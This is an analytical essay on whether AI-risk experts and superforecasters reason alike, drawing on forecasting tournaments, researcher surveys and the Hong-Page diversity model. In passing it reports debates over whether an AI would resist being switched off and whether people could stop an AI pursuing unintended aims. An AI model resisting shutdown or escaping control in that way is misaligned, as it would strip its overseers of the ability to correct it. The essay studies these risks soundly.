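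The organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. To score well, participants had to understand what people on the other side believed. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments, and each team had to summarise the main considerations its members had raised.

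They defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Few events in history, if any, would qualify as a catastrophe. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades.

### The gap between the groups and the spread within them

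Hadshar reports these medians for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, although both forecasts are tiny. Experts and superforecasters also differed on other dangers, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap, in percentage points, was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war.

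The spread of estimates inside each group is very large, and it supports the position better than the gap between medians does, because two perfectly uniform groups could produce that gap. If everybody in one group said 3 per cent and everybody in the other said 0.38 per cent, each would be the kind of like-minded group that worries critics of expert panels. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. On extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' first answers ranged from zero to 21.9 per cent and their final median was one in a million, according to figures that the Institute's staff gave in the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

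The AI experts' answers were less spread out, but their range is more striking because it covers probabilities that people can easily tell apart. Two experts gave far lower answers than the rest. The other 27 gave probabilities of AI causing extinction by 2100 that ranged fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. That almost thousandfold range is much larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

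Some AI experts also sided with the superforecasters. The five who did best at reciprocal scoring had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, which is lower than the median of the superforecasters as a whole. Five people are too few to prove much, and the score may reward something other than good judgment. Superforecasters beat experts at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. But the low answers from these five show that knowing about AI did not lead everyone to the same view of it.

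Different expectations about technology explain only some of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world as much as AI that could. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it.

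The written arguments fit this. Teams disagreed about whether an AI could reach people in remote places or would have any reason to, whether it would try to prevent humans from switching it off, and whether governments and companies would hand it control of important systems. These disputes concern motives, logistics and politics, and few of them can be settled by knowing how to train a neural network.

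The groups agreed more about what to do. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, the time of 100 new researchers, and a new budget of 50 billion dollars among the different risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first for the 50 billion. So the groups mostly agreed that AI deserved more attention, even though their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of eight. The members of a panel setting research priorities may therefore be more alike than their probabilities suggest.

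### Four months of argument

The Institute reports that the debate changed few participants' minds, even among the most active, despite the money on offer for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially shifted the other's views. The Institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed public discussion of AI, and according to Astral Codex Ten most of them still saw no reason to revise their forecasts.

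This is the best evidence for the position, but the debate tested persuasion less well than its length suggests. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread people's attention over far too many questions. They assigned each participant at least 15 and encouraged everyone to look at more. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had forgotten his own reasoning by the time a reply came. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

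One member of McCluskey's group found it deeply mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical work on cause and effect, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had similar doubts they never discussed. Many superforecasters also thought recent progress in AI was the usual hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. If his group was typical, the two sides had not finished sharing what they knew when the tournament ended. Part of their disagreement may therefore still have come from missing information, which months of debate should have removed.

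Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. Ideal reasoners who gradually considered the same evidence should have moved towards one another. The participants did not, which is less puzzling if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely because no result would embarrass them for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This explanation is a problem for the position because people with exactly the same habits of mind can disagree indefinitely if they all defend the views they started with.

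The disagreement was also confined to the long run. Participants agreed much more about what AI would be able to do in the next few years than about its risks, and the two groups made nearly the same forecasts of how well it would perform on standard tests by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were also about equally accurate on the short-run questions. So the two groups did not hold incompatible views of AI, though they drew very different conclusions about the rest of the century.

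There is little sign so far that better debate would bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study in which the Institute had people worried about AI work with sceptics to find the sources of their disagreement. The gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two groups barely moved.

### Experts since the tournament

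About 30 AI experts who volunteered for a long tournament cannot represent their profession, and McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament. Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but allow no debate. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

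The mean estimate of the chance of something like extinction was 16.2 per cent, far above the median of 5 per cent, which implies a long tail of worried researchers. Half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or less. Even if all of them answered exactly 5, the more worried half would have to average 27.4 per cent to produce that mean.

Still, many of these researchers were individually unsure. About two thirds thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two groups is therefore a difference in the probabilities they give to outcomes that nearly all of them take seriously.

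More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which since June 2025 has regularly surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts are a broader group than the AI researchers and safety researchers at issue here. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked them about the same kind of catastrophe as in the tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but specified how fast AI would advance before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

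| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An assumption about the next few years thus changes the median for 2100 fivefold, almost as much as the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in their 2022 forecasts of catastrophe. In their written comments, optimistic and pessimistic experts both accepted that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They still disagreed about whether a disaster could grow to the required size, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

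On several questions the old division between experts and superforecasters has almost vanished, or even reversed. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The Institute now defined it as affordable AI that outdoes nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80 per cent likely. These forecasts do not show that the groups now agree about catastrophe, but superforecasters are clearly no longer the group that doubts AI will have large effects.

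The panel also provides rare evidence of whether people's forecasts change over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without an organised debate. But while 15 per cent of the participants raised their forecasts by more than a point, 11 per cent lowered theirs by as much. The same nine months of AI news pushed some of them in opposite directions. This divergence is better evidence for the position than the tournament's static gap, though people may have followed different parts of the news.

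It is harder to tell from the published medians how far apart individual members of the panel are. The experts' forecast gives artificial general intelligence a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2065. Those 26 years describe how uncertain a typical expert is, not the range of opinion across the panel. The figures would be the same if every expert had given exactly this forecast. The answers about AI's impact by 2040 reveal more about disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI's impact would most likely match electricity's rose from 38 to 53 per cent. More of them agreed the second time, but nearly half still thought another level of impact was more likely.

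Well-known individuals also differ sharply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 per cent. Yann LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Bengio and LeCun are an especially good example for this position because they shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Both helped create the technique that critics say has made AI researchers think alike, yet they disagree strongly about where it leads. Two famous people are not a representative sample, and journalists tend to seek out those with striking views. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also starts from the observation that prominent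 researchers differ dramatically about the risk.

One of the sharpest disputes concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems so quickly that their abilities soon far exceed human ones. Katja Grace (2022) reported that the median researcher in AI Impacts' previous survey gave an argument for such an explosion an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. That median could come from researchers who are all undecided or from a field split between believers and sceptics. Forecasters have kept revising their forecasts since then. In summer 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, again moved forecast dates slightly earlier.

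### How much of the spread comes from the measurement

Much of the widest spread in forecasts arises because very small probabilities are hard to state. A superforecaster who makes many forecasts of 75 per cent can check whether about three quarters of them come true, but nobody can make the millions of forecasts needed to check a probability of one in a million. A person who writes 0.0001 per cent and a person who writes 0.0000001 per cent may both mean that they do not expect the event to happen. Most of the 100-billion-fold range among superforecasters is between people who agree for any practical purpose.

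The form of the question also affects the estimates. In a separate test on members of the public, the Institute found that estimates of the risk of human extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when people saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, since the experts had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

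Experts' answers depend on how questions are worded. In 2022 the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster caused by a failure to control AI at 10 per cent, but the chance of the same outcome from AI in general at only 5 per cent, although the second includes the first. Grace suggests that this might have happened only because different people answered the two questions and many answers fell near the line between 5 and 10 per cent. The 2023 survey produced a larger discrepancy. Researchers collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50 per cent for the full automation of all occupations until 2116. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, but in the survey afterwards they gave only a 13 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence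 by 2070, using a more demanding definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. In an early round of its panel, it asked members what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, and first presented the answers as the probability of each. These differ, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect three panellists in ten to call it rapid. The Institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

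Numbers from different surveys should not be compared when the questions are worded differently. For example, Samotsvety, a group of 13 skilled forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13 per cent. The gap may reflect real disagreement, but a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and Samotsvety's figure assumed that no catastrophe of any kind would strike before sufficiently advanced AI existed. Wording explains much less of the spread within the tournament, because everyone there answered the same questions. If anything, the tournament's materials probably brought the estimates closer together, since its background notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5 per cent.

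Self-selection affects all of these groups. Among the tournament's experts, 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That movement has long been concerned about AI, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect who signed up rather than how expertise affects judgment. The effect of self-selection can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their average answer before the talk was about 50 per cent, three times the mean among AI researchers.

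AI Impacts' surveys have both this problem and the opposite one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in 2023 because many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so pessimists cannot have skewed the results by outlasting everyone else. This is a fair answer about people who started the survey, but it doesn't cover those who, like Dietterich, never did. If others stayed away for his reasons, the survey overstates how worried the field is and probably also understates how divided it is, because the missing people are the ones most likely to have put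 the risk close to zero.

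## The case that most AI risk experts were never ranked by ability

AI Impacts invited researchers to its 2023 survey because they had published at leading AI conferences. It could not have chosen them for their skill at forecasting AI catastrophes, since no such catastrophe has happened and nobody has a record of predicting one. Hong and Page, by contrast, rank their agents on the same problem that the group will then face.

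The model's best agents are alike because they were selected by a single score, whereas nobody has scored AI risk experts on the question they advise on. If this difference matters, the experts are not comparable to the model's top group, however similar they are to each other, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to think alike.

### How people become AI risk experts

AI researchers mostly establish themselves by publishing. Reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough for a conference, and universities and companies look at candidates' papers when they hire. This surely favours people who are good at improving AI systems or explaining how they work. But a reviewer who accepts a paper on image recognition learns nothing about whether its author can predict how AI will affect the world in 2070.

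Safety researchers often enter the field through fellowships, training programmes and jobs, where a mentor or employer chooses among applicants. Some first become known through posts on the field's web forums. Mentors and employers may well consider how an applicant reasons about dangerous AI, which is closer to the relevant ability, but they can only judge whether the reasoning seems good to them, because they have no outcome to compare it with. Applicants have also selected themselves, partly by how worried they are.

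The organisers of the 2022 tournament found their AI experts in much the same way, from publications and work histories. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) treat this as the usual difference between experts and skilled forecasters. Anyone can identify experts from their CVs, but skilled forecasters have to perform well when their forecasts are scored. Atanasov and Himmelstein treat how much expertise helps with forecasting as an empirical question.

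Selection by many different judges also produces a more varied group than ranking on one score. In the lists of top agents printed by Grim and colleagues, the nine best agents on the first landscape use five of the twelve step lengths between them. The first agents listed for each of the first nine landscapes use eleven, about as many as nine agents picked at random. Over 100 landscapes, each step length appeared in between 20 and 30 per cent of the top agents' heuristics, and chance alone would give 25. So top agents in this model are alike only if they were selected on the same landscape. AI researchers who made their names in robotics, speech recognition and learning theory succeeded at different problems.

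### Keeping score of forecasters

Superforecasters are the exception, because they were ranked. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments between university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

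IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum, across all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who gave Berlusconi a 90 per cent chance of leaving would score (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if he left and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if he stayed. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5 on every question with two outcomes.

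The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.42 if she reports 70 per cent, but a worse score of 0.50 if she exaggerates to 90.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project used these scores. The project started its first year with 2,246 people and randomly assigned them to twelve conditions, which differed in training and in whether people worked alone, saw other people's forecasts, worked in teams or traded in a prediction market. At the end of the year, it chose the five best performers from each condition as the first superforecasters and put these 60 people into five elite teams of twelve for the second year.

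This selection is about as close as real life gets to how the theorem forms a top group, but there are differences. Forecasters were picked by rank within each condition, so someone who came sixth in a strong condition missed out, while someone less accurate in a weak one could get in. The 60 were also about one in 37 of the people who started, whereas Hong and Page's ten best agents were one in 132 of their pool. A top group that includes a larger share of the pool is less uniform.

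### Whether the ranking measured skill

If the first year's leaders had merely been lucky, their scores in the second year should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters showed no such decline two years in a row. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), drawing on Tetlock's book about the project, does report some regression towards the mean, with about 70 per cent of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. If rank had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have kept it.

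The two accounts may be compatible. The project moved its top forecasters into elite teams while testing whether their success would last, so better working conditions could have made up for some of the luck they lost. But skill also persisted among ordinary forecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people outside the elite teams and picked the 100 best and 100 worst once the first 25 questions had closed. On average these people had answered only 15 of them. Yet the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the next two years. Kokotajlo puts the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next at 0.65, so one year's results account for about 42 per cent of the variation in the next year's.

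Identifying good forecasters took time. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of later tournaments, found that psychological tests were useful while there were few results, but that past performance became the better guide as results accumulated. There are no such results for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### What the best forecasters had in common

More accurate forecasters tended to do better on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and to be more willing to consider evidence against their own views. These tendencies were weak. In the 2015 study, the most predictive reasoning test accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and the test of open-mindedness for about 1 per cent. The most accurate forecasters could therefore still be quite different kinds of people. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019)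 reports that the superforecasters did share some of their outlook. They were more inclined than others towards a secular view of the world, and treated their beliefs as claims to test.

Superforecasters' working habits are more relevant to whether they share heuristics. As Kokotajlo summarises Tetlock's description, a typical superforecaster starts from how often similar things have happened, adjusts for the details of the case, and then makes many small revisions as news arrives. She also looks for causes that could push the outcome in opposite directions and argues against her own conclusion. Kokotajlo found it hard to tell how much of this description came from data and how much from Tetlock's interviews. The first habit had better evidence, because comparison with similar cases was the only part of the project's training that was associated with significantly better forecasts when people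 reported using it.

One question from the first year shows how such a habit works. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of December. Its best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The method was sensible, but by then everyone who followed it was moving away from the correct answer. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44, slightly worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

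One surprise is weak evidence, and some of the habits on Tetlock's list should make people less likely to get stuck. Holman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Diversity and Democracy* that every agent in Hong and Page's model has a heuristic of the same length, although Page has suggested that people who do well on intelligence tests may have more tools. A forecaster who has learned to try several explanations is like an agent with six or seven step lengths instead of three. Two such agents may share several step lengths and still get stuck less often than two agents with three each and none in common.

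### Teams of the best against ordinary teams

The project assigned people to its ordinary teams without regard to their accuracy, so the second year provides something like Hong and Page's comparison between a top group and a random one. The 2014 paper gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, according to when people made their forecasts:

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
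|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters forecast better in their first week on a question than the ordinary teams did midway through it. The opposite happens in Hong and Page's simulation, where the random group does better.

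This comparison is not a clean test of the theorem, partly because the figures average team members' individual forecasts rather than measuring a solution the team found together. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that they were more likely to share news and ask their teammates questions. Some of their lead may have come from effort, or from the encouragement of a flattering title. But constant revision cannot easily explain why they were already well ahead in the first week, and whatever they had in common did not stop their teams from doing very well.

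### From next year to 2100

The questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 280 times as long as the average question did. Superforecasters are experts on AI catastrophe in the same sense that they were experts on Italian politics only if their skill extends to forecasts that far ahead.

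There is some reason to hope that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-run questions about AI. People who were accurate about one region or type of question tended to be accurate about others, and superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Kokotajlo thinks the habits behind these results look like general ways of finding the truth rather than tricks that work only in geopolitics. But he also says that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty, and that the tournaments provide no direct evidence about the long-run questions that matter for AI.

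The superforecasters also proved themselves on much less extreme probabilities. IARPA chose questions to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent, whereas the superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. Brier scores would hardly distinguish the two groups on such questions anyway. If one group's probabilities were exactly right across a large set of them, it could expect to beat the other by 2 × (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0014 points per question. In the table above, the superforecasters beat the ordinary teams by around 0.1.

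Superforecasters' best-supported habit, starting from how often similar events have happened, may also help least with AI risk. Forecasters could count earlier clashes in the China seas, but people disagree about whether advanced AI belongs with earlier inventions, with nuclear weapons or with the arrival of a more capable species. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the short-run questions, so their record did not give them a clear advantage even on those. Their skill may persist over long periods, but anyone who ranks them above other people on catastrophe in 2100 is assuming that it does.

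### Winners who were only lucky

Holman and colleagues use the term "predictive expertise" for skill where success on one problem predicts success on the next of the same kind. They illustrate the idea with Robert Hodgson's study of the California State Fair's wine competition, in which he served judges the same wine several times without telling them. Only about one judge in ten reliably rated it within the same medal category. Judges who were consistent one year were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next, so promoting the most consistent judges would have rewarded luck.

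They then ran a similar check on Hong and Page's agents. An agent sent round the same circle twice would take exactly the same path, so they split the circle in half and compared each agent's scores on the two halves. Over 100 random landscapes the average correlation was 0.09, so an agent's score on one half explained about 1 per cent of the variation in scores on the other. For the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, the equivalent figure from one year to the next was about 42 per cent.

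Holman and colleagues conclude that the model's best performers are lucky rather than expert. They suggest reading its result as a claim about problems "where there are no real experts", for which a diverse group typically does best. When they make the problem smoother, so that skill carries over to other problems, the best performers often win. Hong and Page could fairly answer that their agents don't need transferable skill, because the group works on the same problem that was used to rank its members. A company that could test applicants on the problem it wanted to solve might well end up with such a group. But nobody can test people in advance on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so any ranking has to come from other questions, and it matters very much whether skill on those questions carries over.

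Critics of expert panels therefore have no group that fits the original model. Superforecasters were ranked, but their success lasted, unlike that of the model's agents. AI researchers and safety researchers were not ranked on forecasting. Even if they all thought alike, the simulation would not show that a random group would do better.

If nobody has ranked AI researchers on their judgment of catastrophe, nobody has shown that their judgment of it is especially good, so this argument gives their defenders only limited help. Superforecasters could be worse off. If the nine best agents from the first landscape were set to work on a new one, they would individually be no better than average, but they would still have only five step lengths between them. Superforecasters would be in the same position on questions about 2100 if their skill extended only a few years ahead while their shared habits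 remained. They would be alike because of a ranking that no longer predicted their accuracy. That would be a stronger objection to relying on them than the theorem provides, but it would need evidence that their skill is limited in this way.

### Prestige as a score

A critic can reply that a field can have a ranking without a formal measure of ability. Most people in AI have some idea of who the leading researchers are, and a government that wants a panel will probably start with them. If papers, jobs and invitations all depend on the same reputation, a career amounts to a single contest, and its winners could be as alike as the nine best agents on a single landscape. Koch and Peterson's history supports this, since researchers came to judge work largely by benchmark accuracy. Prestige can also make newcomers more alike, since students can see what gets people hired and learn to do the same.

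Prestige could be especially likely to produce agreement where nobody can check who is right. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe formal scores for such cases that reward forecasters for being close to the combined forecast of their peers. If the combined forecast is 5 per cent, the squared distance from it is 0.0001 for someone who says 6 per cent and 0.1225 for someone who says 40 per cent, even if 40 per cent is the better estimate. A panel of the top scorers would agree because they were selected for agreeing. The reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament avoided some of this, since a dissenter who understood the majority could still score well. Reputation lacks this safeguard, because people who judge a colleague's argument about AI in 2100 can only compare it with what they already find convincing.

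The reply is more persuasive for safety researchers than for AI researchers. In AI research, prestige comes mainly from building systems and publishing results, which gives people a reason to agree on methods but much less reason to agree about catastrophe. Bengio and LeCun reached the top of that field together but disagree about the danger. Among safety researchers, arguments about the danger help earn a reputation, so a few admired people could influence how everyone else reasons. But academics can also win prestige by being original, and a community that admires clever objections would reward some people for thinking differently.

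A test of whether prestige works like the theorem's score would compare the most admired people in a field with a random sample from that field to see whether the admired people reason more alike. The closest evidence is Klinger and colleagues' tentative finding that several eminent organisations publish on a narrower range of AI topics than others. But two people who publish on the same topic may still expect very different things from AI.

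## Whether disagreement about probabilities shows different ways of reasoning

In Hong and Page's model, agents can work well together even when they give the same answer, and different answers don't guarantee that they can help each other. So if one expert puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30 per cent and another at one in a thousand, the model does not support the conclusion that they reason differently and could correct each other.

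### Different answers, same sticking points

In Romaniega's four-solution example, when agents 1 and 3 start at c, agent 1 moves to d, the best solution, while agent 3 stays at c. Although their answers differ, together they score 0.75, the same as agent 1 alone, because neither can move from b.

Agents 2 and 3 both stay at c if they start there, so they would look identical to anyone who tested them only at c. But they score higher together than either does alone, because each can leave a point where the other is stuck. Disagreement on one question is therefore neither necessary for two people to make a good team nor proof that they would.

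Comparing answers to more questions is more informative. Over all four starting points, agents 1 and 3 give different answers once, agents 2 and 3 twice, and agents 1 and 2 three times. The pairs' scores rise in the same order, from 0.75 to 0.8125 to 1. But asking for the probability of extinction by 2050 and by 2100 is close to asking the same question twice, so a large gap on both is little more informative than a large gap on one.

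Even copies of the same agent can disagree if they start in different places. Agent 2 stays at a if she starts there, but a copy of her who starts at b moves to c. People also start in different places, because they held different opinions before they looked at the evidence.

### One argument, very different probabilities

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will cause an existential catastrophe only if four events happen. Each forecaster estimates the probability of every event given that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the four estimates.

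| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people arrives by 2100 | 90% | 90% |
| It pursues aims that its makers did not intend | 60% | 10% |
| People fail to stop it in time | 60% | 10% |
| Humanity dies out or never recovers | 60% | 10% |
| All four | 19.4% | 0.09% |

Their answers differ by a factor of 216, although they never differ by more than a factor of six on any one step. They also reason in exactly the same way, so if there is a fifth thing to consider, such as people deliberately using AI to kill, both have missed it and neither can point it out to the other.

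The two's different inputs do not show that they reason differently, because people who reason alike from the same evidence can still reach different conclusions if they began with different prior probabilities. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann showed that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they began with identical priors and it is common knowledge among them what each now believes. But the same paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic.

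Suppose one person starts at 20 per cent and another at 0.2 per cent, and both learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Using Bayes' theorem, the first moves to 50 per cent and the second to about 0.8 per cent. They are now further apart in percentage points, even though they used the same evidence and the same rule. Persistent disagreement of the kind the 2022 tournament found may therefore come from different starting points as well as from different ways of weighing evidence. Researchers would need to ask people for more than their final probabilities to tell which.

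### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament by bringing together eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the members of this group.

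The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The study is useful for what it reveals about why the participants disagreed.

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Over eight weeks the participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with somebody from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would shift their forecasts and would usually be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

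The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to recent progress in AI. Only one mentioned a better understanding of the evidence, which was about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

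Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for the other's view, and the lists mostly matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. These sceptics had clearly looked closely at the case for concern, which McCluskey had complained his opponents in the tournament never did.

When the concerned participants summarised their own case, they put first the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that this argument was missing from the sceptics' version. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. A concerned participant, whom the study calls Yael, described the sceptics' view as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the other side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

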